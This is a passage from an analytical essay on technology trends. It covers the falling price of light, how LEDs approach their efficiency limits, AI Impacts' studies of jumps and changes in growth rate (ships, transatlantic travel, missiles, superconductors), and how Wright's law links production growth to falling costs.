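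Kerosene is the best candidate for an immediate gain, since Fouquet and Pearson found in 2012 that its light was cheaper than candlelight from the start. Kerosene mattered most to poorer households, who could buy a lamp without paying for gas pipes. But it never supplied more than a fifth of Britain's light, so it could not lower the average price much.

The high price of electricity at first cancelled the efficiency gain from electric lamps. The filament bulb of 1883 gave about five times as much light per unit of energy as the average British lamp did even in 1900, a jump worth about 60 years of progress at the nineteenth-century rate. But Visualizing Energy reports that electricity initially cost five times as much as gas.

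According to Fouquet and Pearson, electric light became cheaper than gas light only in the 1920s, after 40 years of improvement. By then, electricity had become much cheaper, and tungsten bulbs had replaced the early carbon ones. Gas lighting had also improved, because gas companies responded to electricity with the incandescent mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in the flame. Visualizing Energy nevertheless concludes that electricity made light cheaper at once, because it counts electric lamps as ten times as efficient as gas lamps. That may be true only of the older gas burners, which had no mantle.

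This pattern helps explain why the average price shows a bend. If buyers switch when the new light costs about as much as the old, they save little at first but more later, because the new technology still has room to improve. Our World in Data attributes more of the long-run gain in efficiency to changes of energy source than to improvements within each source. That is compatible with small savings at each switch, since a lamp can be several times as efficient and still give light at the same price if its energy costs more.

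A succession of new technologies can therefore keep a trend going without any of them causing a jump in price. (The record for the most intense artificial light is a different measure, which did jump with argon flashes and lasers.)

### Cheaper energy or better lamps?

Because the price of light is a ratio, the doublings from cheaper energy and from better lamps add up:

| Period | Doublings from cheaper energy | Doublings from more efficient lamps |
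|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1850–1950 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 1950–2000 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Since 1800, better lamps have contributed 9.4 of the 12 doublings. Cheaper energy mattered more before 1800 and again after 1950. Between 1900 and 1950, the average price of lighting energy rose from 6 to 10 pence as households moved from gas to electricity, yet light became 28 times cheaper.

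(The table combines 1850–1950 because the averages for 1900 are inconsistent. Six pence divided by 500 lumen-hours gives £120 per million, less than half the £276 in the series. The likely reason is that people were then using several kinds of light with very different prices.)

Lamp efficiency grew by 0.06 doublings a year in 1850–1950 but by only 0.02 in 1950–2000. Filament bulbs had improved little since the 1930s. Compact fluorescents were about five times as efficient, a clear jump for anyone who bought one, but consumers adopted them so slowly that by 2000 they had barely affected average efficiency.

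### LEDs

For decades, light-emitting diodes (LEDs) served mainly as red indicator lights. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Targeted funding of innovation for the energy transition*, Shuji Nakamura and colleagues made the blue LED that white LEDs depend on in 1992. Most white LEDs shine blue light onto a phosphor, a coating that turns some of it into other colours.

Pattison, Hansen and Tsao (2018) report in *LED lighting efficacy* that the efficiency of cool-white LEDs rose from about 25 to 160 lumens per watt in 15 years, or 0.18 doublings a year. That is more than three times the average rate for lamps since 1800.

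LED bulbs also became much cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson's series leaves out the cost of lamps because they found too few prices. This omission matters more for LEDs, since the first bulbs were expensive. *Light-emitting diode lighting products* (2019) reports that the price of American household LED bulbs fell nearly tenfold within a few years in the early to mid-2010s, while sales rose more than a hundredfold.

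Weinold, Kolesnikov and Anadon, in *Quantifying the Impact of Performance Improvements and Cost Reductions*, modelled the cost of making a small LED in a hypothetical American factory. In 2020 dollars, the cost fell from $1.11 in 2002 to $0.11 in 2012 and $0.05 in 2020. Most of the saving came from larger wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make the chips. One wafer held 851 chips in 2002 and nearly 27,000 in 2020, so each chip's share of the processing cost became much smaller.

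But each chip still needs its own package, and packaging now makes up about 60% of the cost. This helps explain why the decline slowed from 0.33 doublings a year before 2012 to 0.13 afterwards. On these figures, the fast fall in manufacturing costs was temporary.

LEDs may only have continued the old trend in the average efficiency of the world's lamps. The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* (2025) estimates that this average rose from 48 lumens per watt in 2005 to about 100 in 2025. That is 0.05 doublings a year, about the same as Nordhaus's rate for 1800–1992. LEDs themselves improved faster, but people replaced their old lamps gradually.

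Efficiency gains in the newest lamps show signs of slowing. In the European Union's register of lamps, the share giving more than 160 lumens per watt doubled from 4% to 8% between April 2022 and December 2023, but had reached only 10% by November 2025. More than half still gave less than 110 lumens per watt. Prices are still falling, and the average export price of Chinese LED bulbs dropped 22% in 2024. The Alliance reports weak demand and shrinking profits in the industry, so some of that drop probably came from sellers cutting their margins.

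### The ceiling on efficiency

Efficiency in lumens per watt cannot rise forever, because the lumen depends on the human eye. It is the product of two factors:

lumens per watt = share of electrical power that becomes light × lumens per watt of that light

The first factor cannot exceed 100%. The second is highest for pure green light, to which the eye is most sensitive, at 683 lumens per watt. White light must also contain red and blue, which the eye sees less well. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, calculates a maximum of 250 to 370 lumens per watt for a continuous spectrum, depending on how white the light must be and how well it must show colours. Mixing a few narrow bands of colour can give somewhat more, up to 414 according to Pattison and colleagues.

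Real LEDs will fall short of this. Pattison and colleagues estimate that phosphor-based LEDs can reach at most about 255 lumens per watt, because turning blue light into green or red always loses some energy. LEDs that mix separate colours might reach 330, but they need much better green and amber emitters. The best white chips on the market already give 242 lumens per watt in a cool white with mediocre colour rendering, or 208 in a warm white with good colour rendering.

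The average lamp has more room to improve. Going from 100 to 255 lumens per watt would take 1.35 doublings, and reaching 414 would take about two. At the pace of the past 20 years, the world's lamps would average 255 lumens per watt around 2050 and 414 in the 2060s. After that, light could become cheaper only through cheaper electricity and cheaper lamps. The price of energy for lighting has halved about every 75 years since 1800, so unless it starts to fall faster, the price of light will eventually return to a much slower decline.

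## How often do technology trends change their growth rate?

Researchers study computing, DNA sequencing and light partly because their growth rates changed, so these cases can't show how common such changes are. In 2020, Grace counted 15 trends with at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress among the 38 that AI Impacts had studied, which is the nearest thing to a base rate. Growth looks steadier in the databases of technology trends that other researchers have built for forecasting, but those databases could easily hide changes in growth rate.

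### How AI Impacts chose its trends

AI Impacts was looking for one-time jumps rather than changes in growth rate. According to its methodology page, its researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty to readers and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each promising suggestion, they looked for a measure that the technology should have affected, such as how much cotton a person could clean of seeds in a day, and then looked for historical data on that measure. They skipped measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, and gave the number of live fish in Times Square as an example. About fifty suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished when they described the method.

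The researchers worked out how many years early each data point had arrived, compared with the earlier trend. They also judged by eye whether it was a clear departure, since a gain on a sparse or erratic trend may not be surprising even if it is large. AI Impacts gives these totals for the 38 trends:

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
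| Jumps that clearly departed from the trend | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with at least one clear jump | 16 | 12 |

Because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

Grace counted the rate changes afterwards, "at a glance", and warns that the numbers may be a bit off. In 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp rate change, at least one such change coincided with a jump. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with a jump also had a sharp rate change, compared with at most one of the other 18. Grace infers that fast progress is more likely to continue after a jump, but says somebody should check the pattern before relying on it.

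Some of the overlap may come from the method, which compares the first data point after a bend with the old trend. If growth becomes k times as fast just after one data point, and the next point comes s years later, that next point will appear (k − 1)s years early, although the level never jumped. For example, if growth becomes ten times as fast and the data come every five years, the bend also counts as a 45-year jump.

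### Light, cars, books and image recognition

The record for the most intense artificial light had both a one-time jump and a change in growth rate. From 424 BC, the date of the earliest well-attested burning glass, until the 1940s, it rose by about half a percent a year as people went from focused sunlight to burning magnesium and then arc lamps. Manhattan Project scientists then needed very bright flashes to photograph explosions. They surrounded high explosive with argon gas, which the shock wave heated to about 25,000 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* puts this flash about 1,000 years ahead of the old trend.

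The bend was much more important. At the old rate of 0.4% a year that AI Impacts used, 1,000 years of progress is a factor of about 54. The first laser followed in 1960, and Grace reports that the record grew by an average of 90% a year over the 65 years after the argon flash. At that rate, a factor of 54 takes about six years. (The light-intensity page gives 190% a year, but that would multiply intensity by about 10³⁰ in 65 years. The best lasers are only about 10¹⁶ times as intense as an argon flash.)

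The land speed record grew by 164 miles per hour a year after jet cars arrived, but that rate covers only 1964 and 1965, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*. At that rate, the record would have passed 5,000 miles per hour by the mid-1990s. The car Thrust SSC set it at 763 in 1997. Over the longer period, the faster growth looks like a burst, and Grace's count does not separate bursts from lasting changes in growth rate.

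Gutenberg's printing press, developed around 1439, seems to have had a lasting effect on the growth rate of book production in Western Europe. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* finds that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. It also finds jumps ahead of the earlier trend, of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550. However, each production figure is a total for the previous hundred years, and the figures are 50 or 100 years apart, so a jump of about a century may not mean much. Grace considers the faster growth a clearer effect than the jumps.

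The size of this change in growth rate is uncertain, because the estimates for hand-copied books depend on many corrections for gaps and biases in what has survived. Book production also isn't a direct measure of technology. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who made the estimates, found that universities, monasteries and the growth of towns explained almost 60% of the variation in medieval book production per person.

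AlexNet caused no large jump in image recognition. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the 2012 ImageNet competition, while every other entry since the competition began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this improvement at three years of progress if the error rate had been falling linearly, four if it had been falling exponentially, and six if its reciprocal had been rising linearly. The trend before AlexNet consists of only two years of results. It is counted among the 38 trends, although its data end with AlexNet and so could not have shown a change in growth rate.

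### The ships that kept breaking their trend

British warships are an extreme example of how the choice of curve affects the number of breaks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* treats their record tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity, as growing linearly until 1804 and exponentially after that. Measured against this trend, the record had 11 jumps between 1701 and 1867, each putting it 10 to 77 years ahead. The ships' weight had six jumps.

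AI Impacts then tried a hyperbola:

tonnage = 1 / [k(T − t)]^(1/3)

Here k is a constant and T is about 1869. If the formula holds, one divided by the cube of tonnage falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year T. The data are close to that line, and no ship is more than ten years ahead of it.

The growth rate of this curve is 1/[3(T − t)] a year, which is 0.3% in 1769, 1.1% in 1839 and 3.3% in 1859. The rate rises continuously, without any sharp change, so someone who expects exponential growth will keep finding breaks that someone who expects a hyperbola would not.

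The hyperbola removes some of the jumps too easily, though. It predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869, so a ship from 1860 can't be more than nine years ahead of the trend, however big. The ironclad *Warrior*, launched that year, was nine years ahead. The same limit explains why the *Great Eastern*'s lead is so much smaller on a hyperbola.

This problem probably affects other trends in the collection. AI Impacts treated ten of them as linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps, compared with about half of the 20 trends that it always treated the same way.

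### Databases built for forecasting

The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database avoids AI Impacts' main bias because it included technologies mainly based on whether data on them existed. It supplied most of the 66 cost histories that Farmer and Lafond used. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* describes how researchers also used such data to compare forecasting rules, including Moore's law and Wright's law. Wright's law predicts that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

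The selection is also biased. In Farmer and Lafond's list, 43 of the 66 technologies are chemicals, plastics or metals. The chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock, which could well have changed many of those trends. Of the 53 technologies that were clearly improving, only six have more than 30 years of data: transistors, DRAM memory chips, solar panels, magnesium, aluminium and American milk.

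Farmer and Lafond did not count the breaks in their series. The success of their forecasts is some evidence that large breaks are not very common. But each forecast used only the previous five years of changes, so five years after a change in the growth rate, the old rate no longer affected the forecasts. Their model also treats any departure from a constant rate as noise. For DNA sequencing, it estimates that the natural logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.84 a year, with yearly noise of 0.83. Much of that noise probably comes from the burst of rapid cost declines that began in 2007.

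In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016), Magee, Basnet and colleagues provide what looks like stronger evidence of steady growth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance in 28 areas of technology. In every area, r² was above 0.7, meaning the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation. They warn that even the best fits, with r² above 0.9, are not perfect.

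A high r² does not rule out a bend, however, because any series that rises a lot will be fairly close to some straight line. These are the values for noiseless series on a logarithmic scale:

| Shape of the series | r² of the best straight line |
|---|---|
| Growth rate doubles halfway through | 0.97 |
| Growth rate quadruples halfway through | 0.92 |
| No growth in the first half, steady growth in the second | 0.80 |
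| No growth except for one jump halfway through | 0.75 |
| Five equal flat stretches separated by four equal jumps | 0.96 |

All five would pass the 0.7 test, including the one that only jumps once. The results for the 28 areas therefore show that progress was roughly exponential over each whole series, but the growth rate could still have changed greatly within it. Koh and Magee's straight lines for computing likewise did not show the rising growth rates that Nagy and colleagues later found.

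Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis describe much less regular progress in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), which covers 14 technologies in four markets. Performance often stayed flat for a long time and then improved sharply. If so, the yearly growth rate of a single technology changes all the time, but most of these changes do not last. This pattern is compatible with the findings of Magee and colleagues, since a straight line fits a regular staircase almost perfectly, as in the last row of the table. A forecaster who sees three fast years after ten flat ones therefore shouldn't assume that the growth rate has changed permanently.

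### Why there is no reliable rate per decade

A forecaster can't get the chance that a trend's growth rate will change sharply in the next ten years from Grace's count, because the count covers each trend's whole history, and the histories range from three years to several thousand. If sharp changes happen at random and every trend had 50 years of data, finding them in 15 trends out of 38 would imply about one sharp change per trend per century. With 300 years of data each, the same count would imply about one every six centuries.

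The estimated frequency of jumps also depends on how the data are combined. AI Impacts found that trends averaged a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump per year, or 1% per decade. Pooling the years from all trends gives a lower rate, about 0.02% per year or 0.2% per decade, because a few trends contribute thousands of years of poor ancient data.

Even as a simple share of trends, 15 out of 38 is an imprecise estimate. If the 38 trends were a random sample and independent of each other, this result would be consistent with a true share of about 26% to 55%. But the sample isn't random, and the trends aren't independent, since several measure the same buildings or the same Atlantic crossings.

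There is also no clear population from which to draw a random sample, because people can define as many measures of a technology as they like. The choice of measures affects the result. In AI Impacts' collection, the 16 trends that track a secondary feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A collection of production costs, like most of the Performance Curve Database, might well give a different answer from a collection of speed and size records, even without any selection bias.

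Most technologies have no reliably measured trend to sample. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) found reliable measured rates of improvement for just over 30 areas of technology, which account for less than 15% of American patents. In software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance consistently over long periods.

The biases in Grace's figure of 39% partly offset each other. Choosing trends that looked abrupt probably makes it too high for ordinary technologies, especially if jumps and changes in growth rate tend to occur together. But some changes don't show up in short series, and a quick look at a chart will miss most of the moderate ones. The figure is good enough to show that sharp changes in growth rate are not extremely rare. It is not a good estimate of how often a growth rate rises by, say, half and stays there, a change that few existing series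 are long enough to detect.

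## Why do jumps and bends often occur together?

In Grace's count, 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply also jumped at about the same time. One reason is that a new technology can cause both changes, because it improves at its own rate and may beat the old record by a wide margin when it first passes it. Another is that a bend looks like a jump when the data points are far apart.

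### Overtaking

Most of these trends track the best result that any technology has achieved. If f(t) is the performance of the old technology and g(t) that of the new one, then

record(t) = max(f(t), g(t))

Suppose the new technology, g, starts behind the old one, f, but improves faster. The record follows f until the two are equal, and follows g from then on. On a logarithmic chart, the record bends where the lines cross, but does not jump.

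For example, an old technology starts at 64 units and grows by 0.05 doublings a year. A new one starts at 1 unit and grows by 0.35. The new technology is six doublings behind and gains 0.3 doublings a year, so it catches up after 20 years:

| Year | Old technology | New technology | Record | Record if the new technology cannot compete until year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
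| 10 | 91 | 11 | 91 | 91 |
| 20 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 25 | 152 | 431 | 431 | 152 |
| 30 | 181 | 1,448 | 1,448 | 1,448 |
| 40 | 256 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The record's growth becomes seven times as fast in year 20, although neither technology has changed pace. Overtaking can only bend a record upwards, so a slowdown must have some other cause.

The land speed record comes close to this pattern. Craig Breedlove's jet car *Spirit of America* reached 407 miles per hour in September 1963, and no car driven by its wheels has held the record since 1964. But AI Impacts found that this first jet record was not a jump. The very fast growth began with the jet cars that followed.

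### A threshold on another quality

The last column of the table shows what happens if something keeps the new technology out of the contest for ten years after it has caught up. The record then jumps eightfold in year 30, and its growth rate rises at the same moment. If the lines cross at date t* and the new technology can first compete at date T, the jump in doublings is

d = (new growth rate − old growth rate) × (T − t*)

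In this example, the jump is 0.3 × 10, or 3 doublings, which equals 60 years of progress at the old rate. The jump makes up for the extra growth missed during the delay, so from year 30 on, the record is exactly where it would have been without the delay.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic changed in this way in 1919. Until then, ships held the record, which rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight, in a modified bomber, at an average of 106 knots. At the ships' rate, the gain of 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. Subtracting the ten years since the last ship record leaves a jump of 351 years, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*.

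Aircraft had not suddenly become fast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds no jump of more than ten years in their speed until 1956. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft took 16 years to reach that range, and they got faster in the meantime.

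After 1919, the Atlantic speed record followed the aircraft trend, growing about 5% a year, compared with 1.3% for ships. It reached 288 knots in 1945 and 1,569 knots in 1974, when the SR-71 spy plane set the record. Ships stayed on their earlier trend. The liner *United States* crossed in 3.5 days in 1952, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833–1952*. This works out at roughly 35 knots, almost exactly the speed expected from the 1841–1909 trend.

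The date of such a jump depends on how it is measured. Most travellers needed a regular service rather than a single successful flight, and airlines did not seriously compete with the liners until after the Second World War. Propeller planes then crossed the Atlantic in 16 or 17 hours, and jets cut that to seven in 1958.

### Ballistic missiles

The speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic jumped again in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) estimates the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years of progress at the faster rate aircraft had set.

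For aircraft, range and speed were separate qualities. For a ballistic missile they are nearly the same one, because it flies unpowered for most of the way, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile fired at the best angle has

horizontal speed = √(g × range / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. A missile with half that speed covers only a quarter of the distance, so it falls into the sea and does not count in the record at all. Rockets could improve as smoothly as they liked, and the record would still jump when one got across.

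Anyone following the progress of rockets could therefore have predicted that the Atlantic speed record would jump many times over, though not in which year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) shows German V-2 rockets reaching 85 kilometres in 1942 and 174.6 kilometres in 1944. By the same physics, a rocket that can rise 174.6 kilometres can travel about twice that distance horizontally if fired at 45 degrees, with a horizontal speed of about 2,500 knots, nearly nine times the Atlantic record of 1945. Rockets were already faster than aircraft and lacked only range.

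This kind of forecast works only if the forecaster is watching the right technology. *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere's study of the record time for going round the world, describes how the record passed from ships to planes to Yuri Gagarin's rocket. Sempere points out that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating the speed of ships.

The missile also shows that a threshold can cause a jump without faster growth afterwards. AI Impacts believes that modern intercontinental missiles are not much faster than the early ones. The distance a missile must travel largely determines its speed, so there was little left to improve.

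### A new field of search

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911, physicists discovered that mercury superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C, making it the first known superconductor. By the 1970s, the highest known temperature for superconductivity had slowly risen to 23 K, and most physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 K.

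In 1986, researchers found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that superconducts at 35 K. A related material reached 93 K the following year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* calculates that the second discovery was 140 years ahead of the earlier trend of 0.41 K a year. The record rose to 105 K within about a year and 133 K by 1993.

In this case, the jump and the faster growth came from physicists learning where to look, not from a slower technology crossing a threshold. Slides from the National Academies distinguish between finding a new family of compounds, as in 1987, and improving a known one. A new family can bring a jump because its first members may be far better than any earlier compound. Faster growth follows because nobody has yet tried the obvious variations.

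That growth is likely to come in a short burst. Suppose that each new material is a random draw from the same pool. The tenth material has a one-in-ten chance of setting a record by beating the previous nine, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating the previous 99. On average, the first ten materials produce about three records, counting the first material as one, and the next 90 produce about two more. Real researchers choose better than at random, but they try the most promising ideas first.

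At ordinary pressure, the fast run lasted only until 1993. The record then stood at 133 K for more than three decades. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (2026), by Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, reports raising it to 151 K. They squeezed the 1993 material at up to 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled it to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure, which preserved part of the improvement that the pressure had produced. The gain is fragile, as one sample's transition temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after they warmed it to room temperature.

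The faster growth that began with the 1987 discovery lasted six years if materials under high pressure are excluded, but nearly four decades if they are included. Much of the difference comes from a second new field, hydrogen-rich compounds. A lanthanum hydride superconducted at up to 260 K in 2019, and *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) reports a compound that superconducts at 298 K, or about 25 °C. With these materials included, the record rose from 93 K in 1987 to 298 K in 2025, an average of 5.4 K a year, which is 13 times the old rate.

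### Bends that only look like jumps

A sceptic could say that many of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection never happened. If growth becomes k times as fast, a data point s years later will be (k − 1)s years ahead of the old trend, even if the level rose smoothly. For example, if growth becomes ten times as fast and the next data point comes 20 years later, there will appear to be a jump of 180 years.

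Even fairly frequent data do not solve this problem. After a bend that makes growth ten times as fast, the next data point will count as a jump of at least ten years unless it comes within about 13 months. The land speed record grew 91 times as fast with the jet cars of 1964 and 1965 as it had just before them. At that ratio, a gap of seven weeks between records is enough to produce a jump of 12 years, the size of the smallest jump that AI Impacts found in the land speed data.

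The formula (k − 1)s gives the most that a bend alone could add to a jump. Four cases give very different results:

| Case | New rate ÷ old rate | Years since previous point | Most that a bend could add (years) | Measured jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book production, 1500 | 2.4 | 100 | 142 | 180 |
| Atlantic crossing, 1919 | 31 | 10 | about 290 | 351 |
| Superconductors, 1987 | 14 | 1 | 13 | 140 |
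| Aircraft speed, 1956 | 8 | less than 1 | less than 7 | 19 |

A bend could account for most of the jump in book production, but for little of the one in superconductors. It could not account for most of the Atlantic jump, although the numbers alone would allow it, because the record stayed the same from 1909 until 1919 and then quadrupled in a day. Ships were the only way to cross until 1919, and AI Impacts considers the list of liner records fairly complete, so the gap is not due to missing data.

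Missing records are a bigger concern for Concorde. AI Impacts credits it with a 19-year jump in 1973, after 15 years with no known record. An ordinary airliner built in 1965 set a subsonic record in 1979, so an aircraft might have flown that fast in 1965 without anyone recording it. Even then, Concorde would still have been about 20 years ahead.

Of the 15 trends that changed rate, 14 also jumped, which is very unlikely to be chance. If jumps and changes of rate were unrelated, 15 trends drawn at random from the 38 would include about eight of the 20 that jumped, and would include 14 or more only about once in 20,000 draws. The true odds are less extreme, because some trends share events, such as the 1919 flight.

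Sparse data probably explain a good part of the pattern. Simple overtaking should produce plenty of trends that bend without jumping, yet in 14 of the 15, a sharp change of rate coincided with a jump. That would be less surprising if the method turns most sharp bends into jumps of ten years or more. Sparse data are a much weaker explanation for jumps of a century or more in well-recorded trends, which would need a long gap or an enormous change of rate. Subtracting (k − 1)s from every jump in the collection, and checking which gaps were real, would show how many of the 14 matches remain.

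### Is a jump a warning of faster progress?

It may not matter much to a forecaster whether a surprising data point is a true jump or the first sign of a bend, because faster progress is more likely than before in either case. The cause of the jump is a better guide to future progress than its size.

When a jump comes from pushing an old technology unusually far, there is little reason to expect more. Grace reports that after the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, sent shells to a record height of 42 kilometres in 1918, but it had a small payload, poor accuracy and a barrel that needed frequent replacement. The record stood for 24 years, until a different technology, the V-2 rocket, broke it.

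A jump from a new technology or field of search is a more useful warning of faster growth, if there is still room for improvement. Aircraft had plenty of room in 1919, while missiles had almost none in 1957. Even then, we can't tell from the jump how long the faster growth will last. It lasted decades in Atlantic travel, but six years in superconductors at ordinary pressure and four in DNA sequencing.

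## How do growing production and investment make a trend bend?

A trend can bend without a new technology overtaking an old one. Costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience, so if production starts to grow faster, costs may start to fall faster too. Faster growth in research effort can have a similar effect. If effort rises once and then returns to its old growth rate, the trend only moves ahead by a fixed number of years. The trend bends only if effort keeps growing faster than before, as spending on AI training has since about 2012.

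### From production to a trend over time

Wright's law relates the cost of a unit, c, to cumulative production, x, which is the number of units ever made:

c = A x^(−w)

Here A is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w is about 0.32.

The law does not mention time. But suppose that cumulative production grows steadily by g doublings a year, starting from x₀. Then

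log₂ c = log₂ A − w log₂ x₀ − wgt

Cost then halves wg times a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In 1979 the political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out that steady growth in production turns Wright's law into a steady decline in cost over time, as Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* recounts. A change in g, the growth rate of production, therefore changes the slope of the line, even if each doubling of production still cuts cost by the same fraction.

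With w = 0.32, cost falls 5.7% a year if cumulative production grows 20% a year (0.26 doublings), and 12.2% a year if it grows 50% a year (0.58 doublings). Multiplying w by the growth percentages gives about 6% and 16%, but those figures are right only for continuously compounded rates.

A sudden change in yearly output produces a more gradual bend in cost, because cumulative production includes everything made in the past. After a long period of 20% growth, an industry has made six times its current yearly output. If output then grows by 50%, the first year adds only 25% to the total. The table shows how much cost falls in a given year after three different changes in output:

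| Year after the change | Output growth rises to 50% a year | Output doubles once, then grows 20% a year as before | Output stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The one-time doubling causes only a burst of faster progress, although it looks more impressive at first. Cumulative production gradually approaches twice what it would have been, so cost is 14% below its old trend line after five years, 18% below after ten, and eventually 20% below. The whole gain equals 3.8 years of progress at the old rate, which is how long production would have taken to double anyway.

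The last column shows why extrapolating a cost trend can mislead. A factory that makes the same number of units every year keeps gaining experience, but each year adds a smaller proportion to the total. Constant production therefore slows the rate at which costs fall.

### From aeroplanes to 62 technologies

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published the law in 1936. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted cost against an aeroplane's place in the production sequence, using one series of fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another of fewer than 40. Wright thought costs fell because workers became more skilled and had to cope with fewer changes, the time spent setting up machines was shared among more aeroplanes, and better tools let factories hire less skilled workers.

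The usual saving was 20% per doubling, and RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* calls this the "Eighty Per Cent Curve". *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways to manufacture a fixed design. Most later users of the law, however, have applied it to technologies whose designs keep changing.

Wright's law also fits many other products, but a good fit does not show that experience lowers costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used the early years of each series to forecast the later ones, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, which they use to mean a steady decline in any product's cost over time, was nearly as accurate.

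Moore's law and Wright's law predicted costs about equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls at rate m and production grows at rate g, an analyst who fits Wright's law will find an exponent w close to m/g, whatever made the cost fall. The measured values of w were close to this ratio throughout the database. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, by about as much.

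A formula containing both time and cumulative production does not reliably separate their effects. In the 62-technology study, it fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When two variables rise in step, small chance variations in the data determine the estimated effect of each.

Nagy and colleagues point out that if solar panel production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate of decline. Their database had too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth to test which prediction was right. The success of Wright's law in ordinary forecasting is therefore weak evidence that faster production bends a cost trend.

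### Falling costs also increase production

Causation can also run from price to production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses a model by William Nordhaus to explain this problem.

Suppose the cost of a product falls 5% a year because of progress in other industries, and experience has no effect on it. Demand grows by 10% a year for unrelated reasons, plus 1% for every 1% fall in price, so production grows by 15% a year. An analyst who fits Wright's law will find w = 5/15, or 0.33. This matches the aircraft industry's 20% saving per doubling, but a government could not make the product cheaper by buying more of it.

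If experience does lower costs, the two effects reinforce each other. Let a be the rate at which costs fall for outside reasons, d the growth of demand for reasons other than price, and ε the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls 1%. In Nordhaus's model, costs then fall at the rate

(a + wd) / (1 − wε)

This feedback can only enlarge a bend that something else has started. With w = 0.32 and ε = 1, the denominator is 0.68, so any acceleration in outside progress becomes about 1.5 times as large. With ε = 2, it becomes almost three times as large.

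### War production

To measure the effect of experience, economists need a case in which production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. American military production in the Second World War comes close. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Military orders depended on the fighting, and a review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, instead of following the usual exponential path.

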